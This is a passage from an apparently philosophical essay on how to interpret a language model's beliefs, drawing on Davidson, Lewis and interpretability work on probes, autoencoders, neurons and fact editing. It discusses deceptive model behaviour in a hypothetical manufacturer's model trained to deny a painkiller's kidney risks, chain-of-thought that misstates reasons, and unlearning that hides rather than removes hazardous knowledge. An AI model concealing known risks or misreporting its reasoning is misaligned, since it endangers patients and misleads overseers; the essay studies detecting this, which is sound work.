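- Manifestation: he is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
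- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using everything Karl does and all the evidence Karl has encountered, and treating speech as just more behaviour. He would then work out what Karl's sentences mean.

### Narrowing the options

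With these principles an interpreter could make progress on the woman in the sunshine:

1. She records the woman for a month. The woman says "It is raining" on every sunny day and never in the wet. To explain this as a mistake, the interpreter would have to suppose that the woman is wrong every day about something she can see and feel, which charity counts against.
2. She watches what the woman does. Whenever the woman says it, she puts on sunglasses and leaves her umbrella at home. If she wants to be comfortable, she believes that it is sunny. Her sentence must have a different meaning, or she must be lying.
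3. She watches the neighbours. They also say "It is raining" in sunshine, and when they hear it from the woman they hang out their washing. If she were tricking them about the weather, they would be looking for umbrellas. The interpreter provisionally concludes that "It is raining", in the woman's language, is true if and only if it is sunny.
4. She tries the word in other sentences. Reading "rain" as "sunshine" makes sense of "The rain burnt my nose" and "It never rains at night". It would make little sense of "The rain filled the bucket".
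5. She looks for errors. One cloudy morning the woman says "It will rain by noon", and the clouds stay. The interpreter can now recognise an ordinary false belief about the coming weather.

The interpreter then uses what she has learned about the woman's beliefs to correct her reading of the woman's words, and uses the corrected reading to revise her account of the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this process as continuing until the two reach some sort of equilibrium. At each step, the interpreter assumes something about one unknown to learn about another, as when she assumes that the woman wants to be comfortable. Her evidence for these assumptions is that together they make sense of much of what the woman says and does, and she never checks any of them alone.

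Some choices would remain even after a lifetime of recording. Davidson pointed out that we could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, if we also took "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence would keep its truth value. He also considered a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". We can say she means green and is right, or she means blue and is wrong, as long as we stick to our choice. Davidson compared such alternatives to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

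The comparison fits "Rome" better than it fits the emeralds, because both scales give the same answer about which of two cups is hotter, while the two interpretations of "blue" give different answers about whether the speaker has said something true. That difference is important for a test of honesty. If the model on the manufacturer's customer line calls a harmful drug safe, it is telling the truth in an odd vocabulary under one interpretation, and is mistaken or lying under another.

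Lewis accepted that facts about whole sentences may leave open what their parts refer to, and that different interpretations may each satisfy the principles imperfectly. He refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all of them perfectly while disagreeing about what Karl believes. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He offered this as a creed rather than an argument, so a follower of Quine has no reason to accept it.

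### Interpreting a model from its computations

Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, not how anyone could find out his beliefs. Nobody could know every physical fact about a person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that we come much closer with a neural network, because we can record its weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and find out what it would do in other conditions. He therefore proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem, which is to work out a system's attitudes from these facts and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

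Chalmers calls his programme propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the painkiller harms weak kidneys, and a propositional attitude is a state such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. The programme requires more than identifying which concepts are active in a model. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the attitude, because a system that represents a group of people being refused loans could believe this is happening or have it as a goal.

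The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers thinks researchers could keep such a log without first deciding whether the system has a mind, since a thermostat can have a goal in some sense.

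To fill in the log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Many theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or use (what the state leads the system to do). Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open. The methods he surveys tend to have the same weaknesses.

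Causal tracing relies on how a model uses words. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted its activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it stopped giving that answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Altering a layer identified this way made the model place the tower in Rome and even advise visitors to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would make that connection, so the edit may have changed something narrower than a belief.

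Probes depend mainly on information. Most detect one proposition at a time, but Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these could detect propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". To train a probe, researchers need to know which propositions are true, which is easy in a small invented world but hard elsewhere. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals.

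Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody was looking for. In 2024 Anthropic used one with 34 million units on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable. Most appear to stand for concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness, so they don't show what the model believes about Rwanda. Some may not stand for concepts at all. One unit became active when the model was flattering someone, but it may not stand for the concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about flattery.

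A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is already in sentences, some of which mention goals and probabilities. If it were accurate and complete, it would be a thought log. But Chalmers cites evidence that it often misstates why models gave an answer, and it probably leaves out many of their attitudes. It also has to be interpreted, because a model that has changed what it means by "safe" will presumably use the word in the new way in its reasoning too.

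### Too many readings

We might not be able to tell which proposition a state represents, even from a perfect record of a model's computations. One difficulty is that there are endless candidates. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes that p arguably also believes that p or q, for every q, so no log could list every belief. He suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes.

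A harder problem is that many propositions may fit a single state. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, or have no view about where in the house it is. They doubt there is always a deeper fact about which of these propositions he believes. Similarly, a pattern that is active when a model discusses a low-risk drug might represent that the drug is low-risk, that experts consider it low-risk, or that an assistant should call it low-risk.

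Access to the activations helps choose between some of these readings. Researchers can describe a drug that experts wrongly consider harmless and see whether the pattern becomes active. Quine's problem arises only for readings that no such case could separate, and those would also lead us to expect the same behaviour. The pharmacist can accept this indeterminacy, but she still has to deal with readings that agree on every case anyone has tried and differ on the next patient. To rule out the wrong ones, she needs well-chosen cases and a list of candidate readings that includes the right one.

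### Beliefs, goals and actions

An interpreter also needs to know what the speaker wants. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help us infer the third. If a hungry dog digs under a tree, we infer that it expects to find food there. We can do this because we know that animals mostly want to eat, escape, fight and mate. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Saying that its goal is to reduce its training error is like saying that a dog's goal is to have as many descendants as possible. That may explain how the dog came to want food, but it isn't what the dog is thinking about.

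Davidson drew a similar comparison with decision theory, the study of rational choice, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a model recommends the painkiller whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × b > (1 − p) × h

Here p is the model's credence that the drug is safe for this patient, b is the weight it gives to the benefit if the drug is safe, and h is the weight it gives to the harm if the drug is not. If h is nine times b, the model will recommend the drug only when p is above 0.9. If h equals b, p need only be above 0.5. If the model gives weight only to the sale, h is 0, and it will recommend the drug at almost any credence. We can therefore infer little about p from the recommendation unless we know h.

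Observing more of the model's choices can help, just as more sentences helped in the rain example. Researchers could offer the model other drugs, state the risk of each, and find the risk at which it stops recommending them. That would give them the ratio of h to b, and they could then use its choice about the painkiller to put a limit on p. But they would have to assume that the model believed the stated risks and that its goals stayed the same from one choice to the next.

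Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers asked models a multiple-choice question about viruses. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and instructed them to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter might show that the model did not know the answer, that it wanted to deceive the user, or that it was trying to refuse within the permitted format. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes deception less likely, because a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so, though Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may simply have been bad at deceiving.

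They add that a model in an ordinary chat does little except talk, so an interpreter can't follow Lewis and work out its beliefs from its other behaviour before interpreting its words. Models that use tools and carry out tasks give the interpreter more evidence.

### Charity towards a trained speaker

The principle of charity is harder to apply to a model trained to agree with us. The model may say what we believe because it believes it too, or because post-training rewarded such answers.

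Suppose a speaker who shares our beliefs would agree with us on 95% of questions, while one who doesn't would agree on half. If the answers are independent, ten agreements in a row favour shared belief by a factor of (0.95/0.5)^10, or about 600. Now suppose training would make a model agree on 90% of the questions even if it didn't share our beliefs. The same ten agreements then favour shared belief by a factor of only (0.95/0.9)^10, which is less than 2. These figures are invented, but they show how training can make agreement much weaker evidence of shared belief.

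The model may still share our beliefs. If true beliefs help a model to predict text, as Chalmers also thinks they may, we have some reason, before the model says anything, to expect it to share ours. Its agreement with us adds little to that reason. We would learn more from questions that people tend to get wrong but that the model has the evidence to answer correctly, because a model that wanted approval would be more likely to give the popular wrong answer.

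Davidson could reply that charity is a condition of interpreting anyone, not a conclusion from evidence, and that a speaker's training doesn't give us another way to begin. But his interpreter starts out knowing which sentences the speaker holds true, and we often don't know this about a model. It may write a sentence because it is playing a part or following an instruction. If we apply charity to sentences it doesn't hold true, we will credit it with beliefs it doesn't have.

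Lewis's version suits models better because it makes an exception for deception and allows for the speaker's training. For example, we should expect a model to share the errors of the people who rated its answers. However, Lewis also assumes that a single way of learning from evidence could roughly account for both our beliefs and the speaker's, given the evidence each of us has. He makes a parallel assumption about basic values. These assumptions are reasonable for another human being but not obviously true of a neural network. If we assumed that a model had our values, we would be taking for granted one of the things that Smith and colleagues say we don't know.

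### Alien content

Perhaps no English sentence gives the content of a model's state. Cappelen and Dever, who credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires, also speculate that models could have alien contents, which lie beyond human concepts. Chalmers allows that a system might have attitudes to propositions that our language can't express, and suggests that a thought log might need new notation for them.

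A strictly alien content would be one that no phrase captures and that we could not learn. English has no single word for "low-risk for patients over sixty on Tuesdays", but the category isn't alien, because that phrase expresses it. A content also wouldn't be alien if people could learn it through practice and then invent a word for it, as they have done with many scientific concepts.

Suppose a model has an internal state that activates for certain combinations of drug and patient. When researchers suppress the state, the model's recommendations get worse, and patients whose doctors follow the unaltered recommendations suffer fewer injuries. The researchers try describing the state as "low-risk", "gentle on the kidneys" and long combinations of such phrases, but each description that fits the known cases fails on new ones. The model's success would be evidence that the state tracks something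 real, while the failed descriptions would suggest that we lack the concept for it.

The researchers would still have to consider more ordinary explanations. They may not have found the right phrase yet, or the state may combine hundreds of narrow rules of thumb that have no single content. They could also name the property "whatever this state tracks", much as Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one. They could then refer to the property, but they still couldn't say what follows from a drug having it.

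Davidson discusses a well-known reply to the idea of a language that we could not translate, which is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He agreed but thought the reply needed an argument, since otherwise it simply makes translation into our language part of the definition of a language. He argued that the sentences expressing an alien set of concepts would have to be largely true but untranslatable. We understand what it is for a sentence to be true, he claimed, only through examples such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the first. Without translation, we no longer know what we mean when we call the alien sentences true.

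He also considered getting help from an intermediary. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. We would still have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and we would have only our own translation of his words to go on. The same difficulty arises if we ask a model to explain its alien concept in English. Researchers already use models to label the units of sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic did with Claude, and a fluent label could keep us from noticing that nothing in English fits.

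The argument about truth seems to prove less than Davidson wanted, because even if it shows that we couldn't state what would make an alien sentence true, something still might make it true. A child who can't yet understand a page of physics can see that engineers who rely on it build bridges that stand, and so has some reason to think that it contains something true. Davidson could answer that the child may one day learn physics, but then his claim would be only that we could eventually learn any language. That would allow models to have contents that nobody can express at present. The argument is also about speech, while alien contents seem likelier in a model's activations than in its English sentences. Davidson would object to this too, because he denied that creatures without language have beliefs, but that denial needn't follow from a theory that ties content to information and use.

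His view does allow for small failures of translation, which we can recognise because we understand most of what surrounds them. "Safe" could be one of these if it is only the nearest English word for a distinction that the model draws and we don't. The pharmacist could discover this only if she understood most of what the model said about kidneys, doses and injuries, and found that no reading of "safe" fitted the rest.

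## Whether a model's concepts depend on one another

The argument from meaning holism starts from the claim that a concept's links to other concepts and beliefs make it the concept it is. Philosophers have mostly tested this claim against examples, because nobody can cut the link between "whale" and "fish" in Tom's head and see what happens to his other concepts. Researchers can come closer with a language model, because they can measure how it relates words to one another, break its activations into smaller pieces, and change a single fact to find out what else changes.

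### Words and their neighbours

Language models rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar surroundings. Grindrod and colleagues illustrate it with a program that only counts words. In an imaginary collection of texts, "dog" appears near "paws" 50 times, near "bark" 77 times and near "wing" 3 times. The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and those for "bird" are 0, 10 and 47. Each set of counts is a vector, and we can measure how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

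cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.61 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The program therefore places cats closer to dogs than to birds, using only data about which words occur together.

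Modern models learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, but the first stage of training still gives them only patterns in text. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that the picture of meaning behind these models is holistic, meaning that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

They acknowledge but set aside a rival explanation. Perhaps "dog" gets its meaning from people's dealings with dogs, and people write it near "bark" because of what it means. A model would then be inferring meanings from their effects on text, as a detective infers what a burglar did from footprints, and the meanings themselves needn't consist of patterns in text. So how a model learns a word doesn't settle what gives the word its meaning.

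### Comparing two spaces

Fodor and Lepore object to using distances between vectors to explain how two people's concepts can be similar. Any two things are alike in some respect, so a holist has to say which respects matter. Choosing a space of vectors doesn't settle this, because two words could be close together in one space and far apart in another, and we would need a reason to prefer one space. We also can't use distances within Nora's space to measure how far her "whale" is from Tom's, especially if his space has a different number of dimensions.

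Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's coordinates don't matter, only its pattern of distances from other words. An invented example with three words shows how two spaces can share a pattern:

| Word | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| safe | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) |
| harmless | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) |
| whale | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) |

Every vector here has a length of 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For "safe" and "harmless" it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 in the first space, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.48 = 0.96 in the second. In both spaces it is 0.28 for "safe" and "whale" and 0 for "harmless" and "whale". So "safe" has the same neighbours at the same distances in both spaces, although none of the coordinates match and the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

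Real spaces never match this neatly, so researchers compare lists of nearest neighbours. Grindrod and colleagues built a counting model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. The similarity between "know" and "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and the other similarities they list for "know" also changed slightly, as a strict holist would expect. But the words closest to "know" stayed the same, in the same order. Stein uses "glass" twice and Hemingway uses it five times, and its neighbours changed from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words like "saucer" and "waiter".

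Adding 21 million words of philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia had much the same effect on Word2vec. The neighbours of "atomism" changed noticeably, while those of "can" hardly did. In these models, then, words depend on one another, but a change mostly has local effects, and common words change little. This is good evidence that holism doesn't have to make meanings too unstable for communication.

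But the pharmacist needs more than a stable list of neighbours. People write about safety, approval and testing together, so "safe" would probably have similar neighbours whether a model used it for low risk or for regulatory approval. In the Wikipedia model, the two nearest neighbours of "can" are "could" and "must", but telling a patient that she can take two more tablets is different from telling her that she must. Grindrod and colleagues accept that communication succeeds by degrees. They imagine a guest who says he likes peas and discovers at dinner that his host meant marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. With drugs, such a small difference in meaning could injure someone before anybody noticed it.

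### Words as sums of features

Work on features suggests instead that a word's vector is a sum of reusable parts. In early word models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". So "king" may be made of features such as *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. If it is right, "safe" might be made of parts that keep their meaning whatever the model believes about kidneys, and the first step of the argument from holism would be harder to defend.

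The evidence comes mainly from sparse autoencoders. To train one, researchers record a model's activations at one layer while it processes a large amount of text. The autoencoder turns each activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the numbers in f from going below zero and helps to make most of them zero. Each number in f belongs to one unit, and each unit has its own direction in activation space, stored as a column of W_dec. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its unit is, plus a constant. In its basic form, training adjusts the weights to reduce

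loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes using too many units, or using them too strongly, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without a constraint like this, the autoencoder could copy its input. Researchers or a language model then label each unit based on the passages that activate it most.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some of these features function as concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active for many descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a model knows a fact when it has learned a connection between features, such as those for Michael Jordan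 and basketball players.

That would separate meaning from belief, contrary to the argument from holism. Developers could then correct the connection between a painkiller and *harmless* without changing either concept. But Beckmann and Queloz also draw on theories that say a feature represents the bridge only if the model uses it to produce its behaviour concerning the bridge. If those theories are right, a feature's connections help determine what it represents, and we again have to say which ones do.

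### Whether features are parts of meanings

Grindrod argues that features aren't necessarily parts of a word's meaning just because adding them together rebuilds the word's vector. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, so you could rebuild lots of words from a smaller stock of strips. The strips would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings. Similarly, an autoencoder may find efficient pieces of an activation that are not parts of what the word means. Unlike the strips, though, many features are interpretable. This is some evidence for the composition view, so Grindrod examines the features themselves.

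One of his examples is the word "growing" in a sentence from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself growing grim. He chose it because only four features were noticeably active, which should make it a favourable case for the composition view. The features come from an autoencoder trained on a very small language model:

| What the feature responds to | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum |
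|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45% |
| Words that tend to come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8% |

Together, these features describe the role of "growing" in the sentence quite well. But almost all of the word's core meaning is in the feature for "grow", which is hardly simpler than the word itself. The other features concern grammar or the surrounding text.

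Grindrod relates this to what Fodor called the residuum problem. If "red" means *colour* plus something else, we should be able to take *colour* away and consider what remains. But whatever remains has to pick out red things, and it seems that it could do this only by already being a colour, which makes the *colour* part look redundant. A second problem is that features can be active to any degree, and we don't know what it would mean for "king" to be half as royal. Grindrod doesn't claim to have solved either problem.

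Other features look even less like basic ingredients of meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, included features for salt, air conditioning, a keyword in computer code, and the rules for pilots' licences. The penalty on active units can also produce odd categories. If one unit already responds to the name "Lily", a second may respond to women's names other than "Lily", so that only one has to be active at a time.

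Grindrod concludes that word meanings are not made up of features, and proposes adding features to the holist's network alongside words. Like words, features with related meanings tend to lie near each other. A holist can therefore accommodate features, but this doesn't show that features get their meanings from their positions. An atomist could hold that the salt feature represents salt because texts about salt activate it, and that it lies near the pepper feature because people write about salt and pepper together. Grindrod also remarks that autoencoders suggest something like atomism, since they produce a list of features with no relations among them.

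Adding features to the network also raises a technical difficulty. A network needs separate items to connect, but between any two directions there is always a third, so there could be infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that we don't expect to find a meaning halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. This is plausible for human meanings, but someone who thinks models may have alien contents could ask why our expectations should decide the matter.

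### Autoencoders of different sizes

If a model's concepts had basic parts, larger autoencoders should eventually find the same set of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). For GPT-2, they trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 units. They then moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured whether the smaller ones got better at rebuilding activations.

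Adding some of the larger autoencoder's units improved the result, so the smaller one had missed information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 units had one for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Other added units repeated information from similar units already there, which made the result worse until the researchers removed the existing ones. Some of these added units seemed to combine several units from the smaller autoencoder.

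The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose that *blue* and *square* are directions at right angles, and that the activation for a blue square is the sum of a vector of length 1 in each direction. An autoencoder with separate units for *blue* and *square* needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2 to reconstruct this activation. One with a single *blue square* unit, pointing along the diagonal, needs only √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct it equally well. An autoencoder with room for every combination of shape and colour can therefore reduce its loss by giving each combination its own unit.

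Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large autoencoder's 49,152 units to see whether those units had parts. A unit for Einstein split into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct unit from five options 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and much of what distinguished the Einstein unit from others may have been in the rest.

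The results from Leask and colleagues mean that we can't learn how many parts a concept has by counting the units that a particular autoencoder uses for it, though they don't claim that basic units cannot exist, and they didn't study very large autoencoders. A sensible label for a unit also isn't enough to show that the model has the corresponding part. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that autoencoders, probes and even some causal tests can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

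### What single neurons do

A model also has units of its own. In the second part of each layer, thousands of neurons each compute a single number, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the vector for the current token:

new vector = old vector + sum over neurons k of (activation of k × fixed vector of k)

This has the same form as an autoencoder's sum, but the parts belong to the model and don't depend on the choice of autoencoder. Researchers turned away from neurons because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) judged that neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features.

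Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also found that a well-known neuron for both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

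Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They interpreted these contributions with the J-lens, a technique for reading out which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the lens and describe a version that more reliably finds the concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also support studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons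 as with autoencoders.

Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact figure. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Even if most neurons are easy to describe, a model uses many of them together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their predictions almost as good. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to about 286,000 in the largest.

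These findings bear on one way in which concepts could depend on each other. If superposition packed *kidney* and *harbour* into the same neurons, a change to one concept could disturb the other although they are unrelated. The better the evidence that neurons have one main job, the less we need to worry about such accidents. But holists care about a different kind of dependence, in which *kidney* is the concept it is partly because of its links to *blood* and *dose*. A neuron with a single job could still depend on others in this way, just as a goalkeeper has one job but could not have that job without a ball, a goal and other players.

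Cammarata's own findings about network size suggest some such dependence. In image models, he found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. So how much a neuron covers seems to depend on which other neurons the network has. Grindrod and colleagues mention a similar observation by the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, that French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English "sheep" covers only the animal because English has "mutton" for the meat. An atomist could reply that the other neurons only caused a neuron to develop as it did, and that what activates it now determines what it represents.

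Whether a neuron has one job also depends partly on how concepts are related. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. We can call this one job only if we think those things belong together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by identifying a neuron's job from its role in circuits, meaning which neurons activate it and which use its output. They found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. But because this method identifies a neuron's job by its connections, we can't use it to determine whether the neuron would have the same content without them.

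A neuron's function may also be narrower than representing a concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron represents neither of them, and the model needs other neurons as well to represent the evangelist. Similarly, if researchers found a neuron that reliably promotes the word "safe", they would have to find out what else was active with it to tell whether the model was representing low risk or regulatory approval.

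They could also give the model new information about how kidneys clear drugs, then see whether the neuron responds to different drugs. If it did, the model's concept of safety might have changed, or the model might have applied the same concept to new facts. The neuron's activity would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't show on its own which had happened. Someone who accepts Jackman's moderate holism would expect that the model had usually applied the same concept to new facts.

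### Whether a changed fact changes others

Beliefs can depend on one another even if concepts do not. If the pharmacist learns that a painkiller leaves the body through the kidneys, she will expect it to build up in a patient with weak kidneys and lower the dose. Atomists and holists both expect this, because good reasoning includes drawing conclusions from new facts, whatever gives concepts their content. So if a model revises its other beliefs in the same way, that doesn't establish meaning holism.

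It would be more revealing if the model failed to revise them. Suppose developers teach a model that the painkiller leaves the body through the kidneys, and it repeats this when asked but recommends the full dose for everyone, including people with kidney disease. On a theory that ties content to conceptual role, the model's sentence may not express the same belief as the pharmacist's would. On Schwitzgebel's definition, the model may not have the belief\*, since it doesn't draw the plain consequences. The pharmacist couldn't rely on its advice, whatever theory she accepts.

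To test for this, researchers need at least four kinds of question after they have changed a fact:

1. They ask about the fact in the words they used to teach it, and then in other words.
2. They ask about it from the other end, for example which painkillers leave the body through the kidneys.
3. They ask about something that follows from it, such as the dose for a patient with weak kidneys.
4. They ask about unrelated facts, such as the drug's brand name, which should stay the same.

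Researchers first became interested in changing the facts in a language model as a way to keep it up to date. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, cite work from 2021 onwards which argued that developers need to update models because facts change over time. By 2023 several groups were also studying how changing one sentence affects related ones. When Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit partly carried over to related sentences. It changed the model's travel advice but not how it completed a sentence about Rome.

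Kim and Thorne examined a different part of Quine's picture, in which some beliefs are more central than others. When an observation conflicts with a well-established law, we usually look for a special explanation or doubt the observation, and give up the law only as a last resort. Kim and Thorne built 1,709 test cases from simple scientific facts. One paired the fact that young amphibians live in water with an observation of a young amphibian on land. They gave three tasks to models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of Google's Flan-T5.

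In the first task, the models chose between a special explanation of the observation, such as a shortage of food in the water, and a denial of the general fact. All of them chose the special explanation more than 60% of the time, and the GPT models did so about 80% of the time. In the second task, the models chose which statement to revise, and they did much worse. When told that someone had observed a kidney outside the abdomen, GPT-4 gave up the fact that kidneys are in the abdomen rather than the statement that there was no mistake in the observation. The largest Flan-T5 model kept the general fact only 7.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the smallest. In the third task, the models wrote their own conclusions, and the Flan-T5 models kept the general fact no more than 12.5% of the time.

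Kim and Thorne conclude that the models shared only some of the features of a holistic system of beliefs. The second task may exaggerate the problem, because it asked models to choose between revising a fact and revising a statement that there was *no* mistake, and they may have misread the double negative. The third task presented the general fact as a hypothesis to be tested, which could have encouraged models to reject it. The models are also old, and the study is better evidence that a model's apparent priorities can depend on how a question is worded than that models have no central beliefs.

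More recent work helps explain why it is hard to change a fact completely. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls it by several routes. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If they are right, editing only a few of the neurons may leave other routes to the old answer open, which could be what happened with the Eiffel Tower. A larger edit could reach every route, but it would risk damaging other facts that depend on the same neurons. A model's knowledge of the painkiller might be hard to separate from its knowledge of kidneys for much the same reason.

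Training a model to forget something can also have only a partial effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They didn't test whether the models still drew conclusions from the hidden facts, but if a model retains a fact, it may also retain some of the fact's consequences.

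Suppose the painkiller's manufacturer trains the model that answers its customer line to stop mentioning kidney injuries. The model might then deny them however a customer asked, so it would seem to have lost the belief. The pharmacist could learn more by asking it to work out doses for a series of patients, some with weak kidneys, without mentioning safety. If it gave those patients lower doses, it would probably still be relying on the fact it had denied. If it gave everyone the same dose, it might have lost the belief, or the manufacturer might have trained it to hide the belief when working out doses too.

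## How a model's representations change during a conversation

The manufacturer could also change what its model says about the painkiller without retraining the model. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its activations depend on everything in the conversation so far. After a long conversation, the model might represent the drug, the patient or the risk differently, and the pharmacist would want to know whether the model's beliefs had changed too.

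### Words in context

Some change is normal, because people also use words differently in different contexts. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true if a photographer wants something green for a picture, but false if a botanist is trying to identify the plant. Contextualists think the truth of any sentence can vary this way, even if it contains no word like "here" that obviously depends on context. Semantic minimalists instead think each sentence has a fixed literal content, though people may use the sentence to say different things.

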